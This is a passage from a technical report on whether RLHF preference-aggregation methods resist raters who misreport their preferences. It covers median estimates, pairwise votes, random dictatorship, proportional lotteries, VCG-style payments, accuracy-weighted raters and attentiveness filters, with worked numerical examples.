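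Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied lies that, given what the voter knows, never leave the voter worse off than honesty and sometimes leave them better off. A voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no such lie under the Borda count or any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. For a voter who knows all the other votes, finding a profitable lie against Borda is computationally easy. Hiding as few as four pairwise preferences from each of the other ballots makes finding a risk-free lie against Borda computationally hard in the worst case.

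This suggests that developers should keep labels and interim results secret. Conitzer and colleagues note that a voter who knows only the current winner usually has no safe way to lie, while one who knows the current scores often does. A public leaderboard that updates as ratings come in would therefore reveal too much.

Secrecy gives weaker protection than these results may suggest. A computationally hard problem can be easy in most actual cases, as Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge for voting in general. And a rater willing to take a risk needs only a lie that helps on average. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how easily a voter could find such lies. They trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities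 and partial information about the election, such as how many first places each candidate had or which candidate would win each head-to-head contest, and then chose a ranking to submit. With six candidates, there were 720 possible rankings.

Borda was highly manipulable even with limited information. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, was much harder for the networks to exploit, although a voter with full information could gain by lying. The most resistant of the eight rules were Minimax and Split Cycle, both of which elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. These results count against Borda, the rule that ordinary RLHF resembles, but they do not transfer directly to Nash learning, because neither Minimax nor Split Cycle is the maximal lottery.

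Holliday and colleagues studied small elections because a single voter among thousands almost never changes the result. A large pool of raters similarly limits each rater's influence in ordinary RLHF, but some of the methods in this report use far fewer raters. One rater could more easily change a majority vote among ten raters on one prompt, or the estimate of a small group's reward under max-min.

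Raters who want to steer a model also have to predict how training will use their labels. To lie about headings, a rater must know that the preferred response has many of them and that the reward model will generalize to other prompts. The max-min lies require knowing where the developers set each group's zero point. A paid rater may never use the finished model and may have no reason to care what it says about most topics. The results of Kleine Buening and colleagues and of Wojtowicz and colleagues concern what raters could gain, so they do not show how often raters try to manipulate training.

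A coalition can manage with less knowledge. In the Borda example, any number of false reports from 21 to 60 makes A the winner, so the organisers do not need an exact count. They only need to know that B is the main rival and C is far behind, and to tell their supporters to mark B down whenever they can. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) studies coalitions that know nothing about how outsiders vote but know which outcomes each of their joint reports could lead to. It derives impossibility results for rules that use only first choices and for rules that always elect a majority's favourite, and compares how large a coalition must be under each.

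## Which methods limit manipulation, and under what assumptions?

The 1/k bound applies when raters may hold any ranking of three or more responses. Developers can do better if they can assume more about raters or policies, or if they limit the gains from lying instead of ruling them out. The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues assumes that a policy can adjust each feature of its responses separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues let raters vote on two responses at a time. Kim and colleagues allow groups to gain by lying but cap what they can obtain by it. In each case, raters who coordinate can achieve things that a lone liar cannot.

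### The median weight on each feature

Suppose three raters report how much they value longer answers, with weights of 2, 1 and −2. The mean is 1/3, so a policy that maximises average reward gives long answers. If the third rater reports −10 instead, the mean falls to −7/3 and the policy switches to short answers. The median is 1 in both cases. The third rater can change it only by reporting a number above 1, which moves the median further from the −2 they first reported.

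Kleine Buening and colleagues built a training method on this property and named it Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It has five steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's own comparisons. This gives the rater a weight for every feature, known as the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region of weights that are reasonably consistent with the rater's labels. The region shrinks as the rater labels more pairs.
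3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median across raters for each feature. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a collection of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the candidate that makes it look worst.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Step 4 makes the method pessimistic. Suppose a feature can range from −1 to 1 and its candidate medians run from −0.2 to 0.5. The data don't show whether raters want more or less of it, so the safest policy keeps it at zero.

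### Why features must move independently

The guarantee assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature anywhere in its range, independently of the other features. If the method also had every rater's exact weights, the best policy would depend only on the sign of each feature's median weight, setting the feature to its maximum if the median is positive and to its minimum if it is negative.

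Raters then in effect hold a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. No rater gains by voting for the option they like less, so the method is exactly strategyproof in this case.

If the features are tied together, the size of the median matters and lying can pay. Take the responses that Ana and Ben judged in the previous section. A scores 0.5 on both sources and plain wording, while B scores 0.75 on sources and 0 on plain wording. Give Ana and Ben new weights and add a third rater, Cal:

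| | Sources | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ben's weights | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cal's weights | 0.6 | 0 |
| Median, honest reports | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Median if Ana reports 0 for plain wording | 0.6 | 0 |

When everyone reports honestly, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.45, so the policy produces A, which is worth 0.7 to Ana. If she claims not to care about plain wording, A's score drops to 0.3 and the policy produces B, which is worth 0.75 to her. If the policy could also produce a response with B's sources and A's plain wording, it would do so when everyone was honest, and Ana would have no reason to lie.

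Since a policy can mix responses, the assumption holds if the policy can reach every combination of the features' lowest and highest levels. Two features give four combinations, and ten give 1,024. Some combinations may be impossible, such as a very short answer that cites many sources.

The drift penalty used in ordinary RLHF can also reward misreporting, even with a single feature, because a larger median then produces longer answers. In the opening example, the rater with a weight of 1 could get longer answers by reporting 2, which would raise the median to 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of policies to future work, along with rewards that are not weighted sums of features.

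### How noise makes lying profitable again

The method estimates weights from labels, and the estimates can have the wrong sign. Suppose a rater has a weight of 0.1 on some feature and judges 25 pairs of responses that differ by one unit of that feature. An honest rater picks the response with more of the feature about 52.5% of the time, so there is a 40% chance that most of the 25 labels favor the response with less of it. The rater would avoid this risk by always picking the response with more of the feature. With 2,500 honest comparisons, the chance of a wrong majority falls below 1%.

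Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, lying gains rater i no more than

constant · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons per rater. Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons from everyone. The factor κ_i is large when the rater's pairs reveal little about some of the features that a policy could produce. It depends on which pairs the developers chose, so the rater's labels cannot change it. Performance guarantees for RLHF usually require good data only about the best policy, but a liar might steer training towards any policy, so here the data must cover them all.

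The constant can also be large, because the estimation result behind the bound includes the factor 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the limit on the size of rewards. This factor is about 5 when R is 1 and about 150 when R is 5. For a dataset like Community Alignment, with 3,603 raters and a median of 67 comparisons each, the square root alone is about 0.6 if there are 15 features and δ is 5%. Multiplied by 5, it exceeds the whole range of rewards from −1 to 1 unless κ_i is small. The bound may then be too loose to be useful, although the actual gain from lying could be far below it.

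### What the median costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the average welfare that the method loses when raters are honest. Up to constants, the bound is

√(d · log(k/δ) / k) + k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how poorly the raters' pairs cover the best policy. The left term allows for the gap between the median and the mean, and shrinks as raters join. The right term allows for estimation error. Going from 10 raters to 100 multiplies it by at least ten, and it takes over 100 times as many comparisons per rater to offset this. The same bound holds if raters lie, provided each uses a strategy that is never worse for them than any other.

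They conclude from this that the method approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons both increase. But the left term needs a condition they don't state, which is that the raters' weights are spread evenly around the mean. Their proof treats the median of many raters' weights as close to the mean, and this is incorrect if the weights are skewed.

In the Pell Grant example, the weights on the information about aid are skewed, with a mean of 1.2 but a median of −1 regardless of the number of raters. The median method therefore leaves the information out, as RLHF does. The median doesn't depend on how far a report lies from the others, so neither an exaggerated −10 nor the low-income students' sincere 10 gets extra influence.

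### Voting on one pair at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses to each query. They assume developers know how much weight each rater gives every feature. The method uses these weights to work out which response each rater prefers in each pair, and discards how strongly they prefer it. A voting rule then picks one response from each pair separately.

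Many voting rules qualify, provided that an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely and a response with unanimous support always wins. Examples include a simple majority and a rule that changes a default answer only if two thirds of raters agree. Developers can use different rules for different pairs of responses.

Holding a separate vote on each pair of responses is strategyproof because a rater's vote on one pair affects only that pair. Voting for the response they prefer can't hurt them on that pair, so a rater who reports honestly casts their best vote on every pair. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because only two responses can win each vote.

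The restriction to pairs is a serious limitation for a chatbot, which can write any number of responses to a prompt. If developers use pairwise votes to pick one winner from three or more responses, a vote between B and C can affect whether A wins, and raters may again gain by lying. The proof also assumes that raters value each answer separately, which isn't true of someone who wants the model to treat two related questions consistently.

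### Turning a lottery into one model

Random dictatorship belongs to this family if it draws a new rater for each query. If the draw's weights don't depend on anyone's reports, raters do best by reporting their true preferences, even if they don't know the weights.

Developers could run this lottery by storing a separate model for every rater and drawing one for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each rater the same average utility as the lottery. They describe a model by its impact. To calculate it, they subtract one half from the model's probability of choosing the first response in a pair, multiply the result by the difference in features between the two responses, and average over all the pairs the model will face. Multiplying a rater's weights by the impact gives the rater's average gain in utility over a coin toss, so any two models with the same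 impact are equally good for that rater.

To build the single model, developers work out the ideal impact for each rater and average these impacts using the lottery's weights. They then find reward weights that make a Bradley–Terry model produce this average. Exactly one set of reward weights does this, ignoring combinations of features that never differ within a pair, unless the average lies on the edge of what any model can achieve. This can happen if all raters agree about a pair, because the model would need infinite reward weights to choose the same response every time. Developers can still get as close to such an average as they like.

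The single model does not match the lottery's probabilities on every pair of responses. Suppose one response is 100 words longer than the other in half of the pairs, and 200 words longer in the rest. Seventy raters like length and 30 dislike it, each in proportion to the number of words. The lottery picks the longer response 70% of the time in both kinds of pair. A model with one weight on length must favour the longer response more when the difference is larger, so it picks the longer response 63% of the time when the difference is 100 words and 74% when it is 200. The shortfall of about 7 points in the 100-word pairs balances the excess of about 4 points in the 200-word pairs, because picking the longer response adds twice as many words in the latter.

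### Why pooled RLHF needs noiseless labels

In this setting, pooled RLHF amounts to copying a randomly drawn rater, including that rater's mistakes. If raters make no mistakes and are all equally likely to label any given pair, the result is a random dictatorship with equal weights. If some raters label certain pairs more often than others do, the result is still a strategyproof vote, but the raters' weights differ from pair to pair.

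When labels are noisy, raters can benefit from exaggerating their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues bound the distance between the impact of pooled RLHF and that of random dictatorship. Each rater adds to the bound a term proportional to e^(−ηm), where η is how reliably raters choose the response they prefer and m is that rater's smallest utility gap in any pair. With a gap of 0.5, e^(−ηm) is 0.61 when η is 1 and 0.007 when η is 10. Because m is the smallest gap, a single pair of responses that a rater values almost equally keeps the bound loose.

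Real labels are noisy, and in kidney allocation data analysed by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people gave a different answer to 6.9% of repeated questions. Developers could first estimate each person's weights and then count only the direction of each preference, but estimation errors could reverse a vote, as they can in the median method. The theorems about voting don't account for these errors.

### What a random rater loses

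Random dictatorship ignores how much people care, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its distortion has no upper limit. In the Pell Grant example, it includes the information 20% of the time and scores −0.36, which is worse than tossing a coin (0) or always including the information (0.6). Distortion can become so extreme partly because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to the coin toss, so even the best policy can score close to zero.

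The welfare lost is provably at most a constant times the average distance between individual raters' weights and the population's average weights, so the loss is small when raters want similar things.

One study used people's real choices about kidney patients, recipients of surplus food, the trolley problems of the Moral Machine experiment, and chatbot answers from Community Alignment. It estimated each person's weights and then applied every method to the observed pairs. Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, and lost less where the typical majority was larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed in how much they cared about them. In the other two datasets, they also often disagreed about which features were good. When the simulated choices were nearly free of mistakes, welfare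 varied less between people under random dictatorship than under the other methods.

These results were calculated from fitted preferences, and the experiments did not train a language model or test lying. The fitted weights predicted 88% of held-out choices about kidneys and 75% of those in Community Alignment, but only 60% in the Moral Machine data, where a coin toss would get 50%. If a person's weights are wrong, the calculation will be wrong about both how they would vote and how much they would benefit.

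### Floors on harm

Random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare each left some people in the Community Alignment dataset worse off than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose maximising average welfare while keeping each rater's welfare above a floor. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below their floors.

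The floor is hard to set. In the earlier 95/5 example, the majority prefers A to B by 0.2 and the minority prefers B to A by 0.25. If neither group may do worse than under a coin toss, the policy has to give each response half the time, because any other mixture puts one group below the floor. Lowering the floor to −0.05 lets the policy give A up to 70% of the time. Groups can compromise more easily when there are many questions, since each can lose on some and win on others.

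Floors protect people from harm but don't make a method strategyproof. If the minority claims a gap of 2.5 instead of 0.25, a floor of −0.05 allows A only 52% of the time. One remedy is to define the floor as a fraction of the most a group could gain. If a group may lose up to 40% of that amount, A can appear 70% of the time whatever gap the minority claims. But with several questions, the minority could still misstate which ones matter most to it.

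In the Community Alignment calculations, higher floors removed the harm but reduced average welfare. A few raters whose floors took effect caused most of the reduction, so a strategic rater would want to appear to be one of them.

### Answers in proportion to first choices

Kim and colleagues define a group as all the raters who share a first choice. They propose two axioms for a policy, where w is a group's share of raters:

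- **Population-proportional alignment:** the probability of the group's favourite, divided by w, is at least α. The number α must be above zero but may depend on the population. If α is 1, every response appears exactly as often as raters rank it first.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** however the group misreports, the probability of its favourite is at most γ₁w + γ₂. Here γ₁ is above zero and the two numbers add up to one, so a group can make its favourite certain only if it includes everyone.

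Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms perfectly, but pooled comparisons hide first choices. They do set an upper limit, because everyone who ranks A first also picks A in every comparison. If only 30% of raters prefer A to some rival, at most 30% can rank A first. Let u(y) be the share of raters who choose y in its worst contest. The algorithm sets

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

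In the earlier 60/40 example, the worst results are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. The policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, exactly matching the first choices. In the earlier cycle, where a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the match is close:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who rank it first | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Share in its worst contest | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Probability under the new rule | 29% | 38% | 33% |
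| Probability under Nash learning | 33% | 44% | 22% |

The probability of each response is at least 1/(sum of u) times the share of raters who rank it first. This multiplier is 95% in the cycle, and developers can calculate it for any dataset without knowing anyone's first choice. If every pair is tied, it falls to 2/M for M responses, which is 67% for three responses but 2% for a hundred. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using pooled comparisons can guarantee a multiplier above 2/M for every population.

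The rule works less well with many responses, because a response can have a positive u even if nobody ranks it first. If we add 100 poor responses to the 60/40 example, and each gets 5% in its worst contest, their u values sum to 5, compared with 1 for A, B and C. A's probability then drops from 60% to 10%. Paraphrases of A can instead raise its probability. If A appears in four wordings that raters like equally, each has a worst result of 50%, and their combined probability is 83%, up from 60% for A alone.

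### A cap on what a group can gain

Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm satisfies the second axiom with γ₁ and γ₂ both equal to ½. An honest group already prefers its favourite in every comparison, so lying cannot improve the favourite's worst result. It can lower the rivals' results, but each rival keeps the support of everyone who ranks it first. The rivals' values of u therefore add up to at least 1 − w, and the favourite's probability is at most

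u / (u + 1 − w),

which is never more than (1 + w)/2. If both u and w are at most one half, the group cannot push its favourite above 50%.

The Borda count has no such cap. In an example from the paper, 30% of raters rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, another 45% rank them Y, X, Z, and the remaining 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X has the highest Borda score. If the 45% falsely rank X last, Y wins, and a policy that maximises reward always gives Y.

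Nash learning, which produces a maximal lottery, can be just as vulnerable. Suppose 34.3% of raters rank X first, 32.3% rank Y first and 33.3% rank Z first, and each group splits evenly over the other two. X narrowly beats both rivals, so the lottery always picks it. If Z's supporters all claim to prefer Y to X, they create a cycle: Y beats X by a large margin, X narrowly beats Z, and Z narrowly beats Y. As in the earlier cycle, a large margin between two responses favours the third, so the lottery now picks Z with 94% probability.

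The next table applies the new rule to both lies:

| Lying group | Rule | Favourite's probability, honest | Favourite's probability after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% who like Y | Borda | 0% | 100% |
| 45% who like Y | Population-proportional | 36% | 45% |
| 33% who like Z | Maximal lottery | 0% | 94% |
| 33% who like Z | Population-proportional | 33% | 37% |

Lying can still help a group under the new rule, but in the first example it raises Y only to its supporters' share of the population. In the 60/40 example, neither group can gain by lying. If A's supporters falsely rank B below C, as they did under Borda, C's worst result rises to 40% and A's probability falls from 60% to 43%.

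This is weaker than strategyproofness. It limits how far a group can inflate its favourite but doesn't remove the incentive to lie, and it measures success only by how often the favourite appears. If raters care only about that, every group does best by naming its true favourite and lying only about the rest. A rater who also cares about their second choice may gain from other lies.

### Proportionality against majority rule

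A proportional policy sometimes gives an answer when most raters would prefer another. No rule can satisfy the first axiom and also always choose a Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a point between the two by making each response's probability proportional to u · exp(t · u). When t is 0, this is the original rule. In the 60/40 example, setting t to 10 makes the policy choose A 92% of the time. As t grows without limit, the policy approaches the Minimax rule, which chooses the response whose worst head-to-head result is best. Minimax is one of the two rules that Holliday and colleagues' neural networks were least able to manipulate.

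The test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, with 100,000 comparisons drawn in each run. With t at 0, each film's probability of being chosen was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first. Under RLHF and Nash learning, the lowest such ratio was 0%. However, the new method's policy beat a random choice of film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. When one group lied about its preferences, the probability of its favourite film rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the new method with t at 1.

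The language-model tests were less convincing. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to name a favourite colour, using 1,000 simulated raters and ten colours. With t at 0, the worst-treated colour appeared only 9% as often as it should have. In a separate simulation with 20 responses, the exact rule guaranteed an average of 34%, so much of the shortfall probably came from training the network. DPO scored 0% on the same measure, but it beat the original model 86% of the time, compared with 62% for Kim and colleagues' method.

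In two tests with longer answers, GPT-4.1 simulated two groups, one of 80% and one of 20%, and judged which group each answer suited. The worst-served group received 50% of its share instead of 38% when the groups differed over style, but only 14% instead of 13% when they differed over the level of expertise. None of the language-model tests measured manipulation.

### When raters coordinate

Suppose three raters use the median method with two features that can each range from −1 to 1. Their true weights are (1.5, −1), (−1, 1.5) and (−1, −1). The median weight on both features is −1, so the policy sets both to −1. The first rater wants more of the first feature and the second rater wants more of the second, but in each case the other two raters outvote them.

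Neither can gain by lying alone, but they can trade votes. If both report positive weights on both features, the medians become positive and the policy sets both features to 1:

| | First rater | Second rater | Third rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| First two trade votes | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Second rater breaks the deal | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The trade reverses the third rater's result and lowers total welfare. If the second rater returns to honest labels while the first keeps the promise, the second gets 2.5 instead of 0.5 and the first gets −2.5. The first rater has the same incentive to break the deal. A single rater always does best here by labeling honestly, so such a deal holds only if the partners trust each other or can check each other's labels. Keeping labels secret, even from a rater's allies, would make deals harder to enforce.

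Raters can also trade votes when a separate majority vote decides each pair. A rater who cares more about one pair can get another rater's vote on it by voting against a mild preference of their own on a different pair.

Random dictatorship does not prevent trading either, but it reduces its effect. With equal weights in the same example, honest reports give the first two raters an average of −0.17 each and the third 0.67. If the first two agree to ask for high levels of both features, they get 0.17 each and the third gets −0.67. They gain because this compromise suits both better than taking turns to get their own way. However, they control only two thirds of the draws, and each person's gain or loss is a third of what it was under the median method.

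A coalition with 5% of the weight can change up to 5% of a random dictatorship's answers, even if all the other raters object. Under a median or majority vote, its influence depends on how close the vote is. If 95 of 100 raters oppose something, the other five cannot get it. If the vote is 51 to 49, two raters who switch sides can reverse every answer that depends on it.

Kim and colleagues' cap covers raters who share a favourite, but the same reasoning extends to coalitions of raters with different favourites. Every other response keeps the support of the honest raters who rank it first, however the coalition lies. Suppose 10% of raters together promote a response that everyone else ranks last. It gets at most 10% of the vote in any contest, and the other responses' values of u add up to at least 90%, so the policy produces it at most 10% of the time. The limit is looser for a response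 that many raters outside the coalition like but none of them ranks first. If nearly everyone prefers it to each alternative, the same coalition could push it to about 53%.

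## Can payment or a track record make honest rating worthwhile?

Random dictatorship and the median method limit the gains from lying by ignoring how strongly raters feel. Developers who can charge raters for their influence can use that information, because raters then have to pay for the effect of exaggerating. Developers who use the same raters for a long time can instead give more weight to those whose past ratings proved accurate. Both approaches have been proved to make honesty the best strategy, but under strong assumptions about what raters want.

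### Paying for the loss you cause

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment charges each rater for the loss that their report causes the other raters. Developers choose the response with the highest total reported value. To find one rater's charge, they work out which response they would have chosen without that rater. The charge is that response's total reported value to the other raters, minus the total reported value to them of the response actually chosen.

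Take Ana and Ben's two responses from the earlier example, with the values now in dollars. A is worth $50 to each of them, while B is worth $75 to Ana and nothing to Ben:

| | Both honest | Ana claims A is worth $0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total for A | $100 | $50 |
| Reported total for B | $75 | $75 |
| Response chosen | A | B |
| Ana's true value | $50 | $75 |
| Ana's charge (Ben's loss) | $0 | $50 |
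| What Ana keeps | $50 | $25 |

The lie would gain Ana $25 without payments, but with them it costs her $25. Ben also pays $25 when both are honest, because Ana would have had B without him.

Ana's net benefit after paying is her true value for the chosen response, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount her report cannot affect. She therefore wants developers to choose the response with the highest sum of her true value and the others' reports, and they do so if she reports honestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only rules without payments.

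The payment does not stop raters from colluding. Suppose Ben values A at $50, and two other raters value B at $10 each. If both claim that B is worth $60 to them, B wins by $120 to $50. B would still have won by $60 to $50 if either rater had stayed away, so neither pays anything.

### Charging groups for a shared model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the idea to groups, such as company departments, that share one fine-tuned model and its cost. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Training maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without payments, a group that values every response at least a little, but some more than others, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite response.

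The usual VCG formula doesn't fit because the drift penalty isn't part of any group's welfare. Sun and colleagues subtract the penalty from the other groups' total welfare and charge each group the amount by which its report lowers that difference. They prove that each group then does best by reporting its size and rewards honestly, whatever the others report. Charges are never negative, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. If training uses reward models that differ from the reported ones by up to ε, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by lying.

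With a KL penalty, any two payment rules that make honesty the best strategy differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Developers could therefore pay each group a fixed fee and deduct its charge, which would suit raters who expect to be paid.

The method does not extend to the Nash product or max-min. In the earlier 95/5 example, no payment could make max-min strategyproof. The policy gives B 73% of the time if the minority reports 0 for A and 0.9 for B, and 100% of the time if it reports 0 and 0.6. The increase is worth 0.25 to a minority with the first set of values and 0.16 to one with the second. The second report would therefore have to cost at least 0.25 more than the first to stop a minority with the first set of values from claiming the second, but at most 0.16 more to stop one with the second set from claiming the first.

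Calculating exact charges requires one extra training run per group, with that group left out. Developers could instead compare the final model with checkpoints saved during training, but this loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but some charges may become negative.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments with pairs of reward models standing in for groups, such as one that favoured harmless answers and one that favoured humour. To reduce training, they used the rewarded-soups method and chose among averages of Llama-2 7B models. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences from the other group got a model that better matched its preferences, but the charge outweighed the gain in every case. The tests did not require any real group to decide what a model was worth to it.

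The theory also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone and sets no limit on what a group can spend. In the Pell Grant example, each low-income student gains ten times as much from the information as each other user loses. If a dollar also matters ten times as much to those students, each student's gain is worth the same in dollars as each other user's loss. The other users, who make up 80% of the total, then outbid the students, and the policy leaves the information out.

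*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* applies payments to individual raters, who report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. The paper assumes that a rater's utility depends on the distance between their own probabilities and the combined probabilities, and on a cost that the developers impose. It sets the cost so that raters do best by reporting honestly, and shows that its aggregation rule maximises social welfare under this model. But developers have to know how raters measure that distance, and a rater may care more about what the trained policy does than about how close the combined probabilities are to their own.

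### Advertisers who pay to influence an answer

Charging for influence is more natural in advertising. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to shift a chatbot's reply towards one they prefer. MOSAIC runs separately for each query and doesn't require training a new model.

VCG can lose its guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy when developers cannot find the exact best outcome, and they cannot search every possible reply to find it. MOSAIC instead generates a limited set of candidate replies and assigns each a probability. A reply's probability rises with the advertisers' total reported reward for it and with its likelihood under an ordinary reference model. The payment rule makes honest reporting each advertiser's best strategy for any set of candidates,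 even a poor one. As the number of candidates grows, the probabilities approach those of an optimally fine-tuned model.

Suppose there is one advertiser and two candidates, and the reference model would mention the brand 20% of the time. A mention is worth 2 to the advertiser, and the drift price is 1:

| Reported value of a mention | Chance of a mention | True expected value | Charge | What the advertiser keeps |
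|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 65% | 1.30 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 93% | 1.86 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

With no rival advertisers, an advertiser's charge equals the drift penalty its report causes. Soumalias and colleagues prove that an honest advertiser who values every candidate reply at zero or more never expects to lose. They cannot guarantee this for an advertiser who dislikes some replies, and that advertiser may still face those replies if it stays out.

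In tests on 50 queries, each run with 25 random seeds and two invented advertisers, 20 candidates were almost enough to match the estimated optimum. The users who read the replies don't submit reports in this auction. Only the reference model represents their interests, so the payments protect the auction from dishonest advertisers but don't show that users like the result.

### Weighting raters by past accuracy

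Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence instead of money as the reward. In each round, raters state how likely it is that one response is better than another. The system takes a weighted average of their answers as the training label. It later learns from customers' experience which response was better, recorded as p = 1 or p = 0, and updates each rater's weight:

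new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average of (report − p)²)

The average covers all the prompts in that round, and α sets how quickly inaccurate raters lose weight.

If a rater believes that the chance is q, reporting r gives an expected squared error of (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when r equals q. A rater who believes 60% expects an error of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.40 from reporting 100%. Because the weight falls linearly with the error, the honest report also gives the highest expected weight. Hedge, a standard online-learning rule, instead multiplies the weight by e^(−η·error). With η at 1 and one prompt, the same rater would maximize their expected weight after a single round by reporting about 68% rather than 60%.

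Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the system's total squared error minus that of the rater who turns out to be most accurate. With N raters, T rounds and a suitable α, regret is at most 3√(T · ln N / 2), so the average per round shrinks towards zero, though this can take a long time. With 100 raters, the bound stays above 0.25 per round until round 332, or more than six years of the weekly updates they suggest. Always answering 50% would give a squared error of only 0.25 per round. The actual regret may be much smaller than the bound, and it fell steadily in their simulations, which used randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

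The proof assumes that raters want as much total weight as possible. A rater who wants to change the policy on one topic might accept losing some weight to do so. With 100 raters, 100 rounds and 50 prompts per round, α is about 0.2, so a false report on one prompt reduces the rater's weight by at most 0.4%, and in the last round there is no penalty for lying.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies the same rule to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested. Road sensors or transmission records supply the answer later. If that answer is wrong with probability at most ε, independently of the reports, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε. The paper also adapts the method to collect a report from only one rater per round.

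They tested the rule by training GPT-2 to predict whether radio channels were busy, over 20 rounds with 20,000 training examples each. The rule produced the highest share of test questions that the trained model answered correctly and the original model got wrong. That measure leaves out questions that only the original answered correctly, so it may overstate the improvement.

### Checking users against a stronger model

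Some chatbots occasionally show users two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own question, but they may click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other, and checking how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer. They assume that

chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η · (μ − ½),

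where μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model should win and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 70%, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time has an η of 0.5. An expectation-maximization algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and how attentive each one is, and developers keep only the labels from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models.

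Clicks alone are not enough to separate η from μ. A fully attentive user (η = 1) with a μ of 60% behaves exactly like a user with an η of 0.2 and a μ of 100%. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

Short histories can also mislead. If developers require a user to choose the stronger model in at least 12 of 20 comparisons and μ is 70%, about 25% of random clickers would pass and 11% of fully attentive users would fail. The filter also gives users no reason to be honest, because someone who recognises the stronger model's answers can choose them on most topics and misreport on the few that matter to them.

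### When no answer is right

Whether a road is congested is a question of fact, but customers may reasonably disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be. Hao and Duan's system treats a rater's preference and the rater's prediction of what customers will prefer as the same number, though the two can differ widely on a contested question.

Suppose 80% of raters and customers prefer A, and 20% prefer B. All raters report honestly, with those in the majority reporting 0.9 for A and those in the minority reporting 0.1. If a random customer supplies each answer, the majority's expected error is 0.17 and the minority's is 0.65. With α at 0.1 and many such prompts per round, a minority rater has about 8% as much weight as a majority rater after 50 rounds, and the minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 2%.

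Minority raters can keep their weight by reporting 0.8, the share of customers who prefer A, but the system then learns nothing about what those raters want. The guarantee for noisy verification doesn't cover this problem, because the customers' choices contain no random error to remove.

Estimating the right answer from the raters' own ratings does not guarantee that honest rating is worthwhile. Hao and Duan show that raters can gain by siding with the majority under a common method of this kind, which gives more weight to raters who agree with the estimated answer.

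Cai and Li's filter has a similar weakness. Suppose a careful user likes short answers and chooses the weaker, terser model 70% of the time. With μ at 70%, matching those choices would require an η of −1, which is outside the permitted range. The estimate moves towards zero instead, so the method treats a consistent preference as random clicking. Cai and Li suggest clustering users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies. That could help, but developers would have to notice the difference before discarding the labels.

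### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it needs no verified answer. The best-known version for opinions is Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of raters who gave it and the geometric mean of the predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

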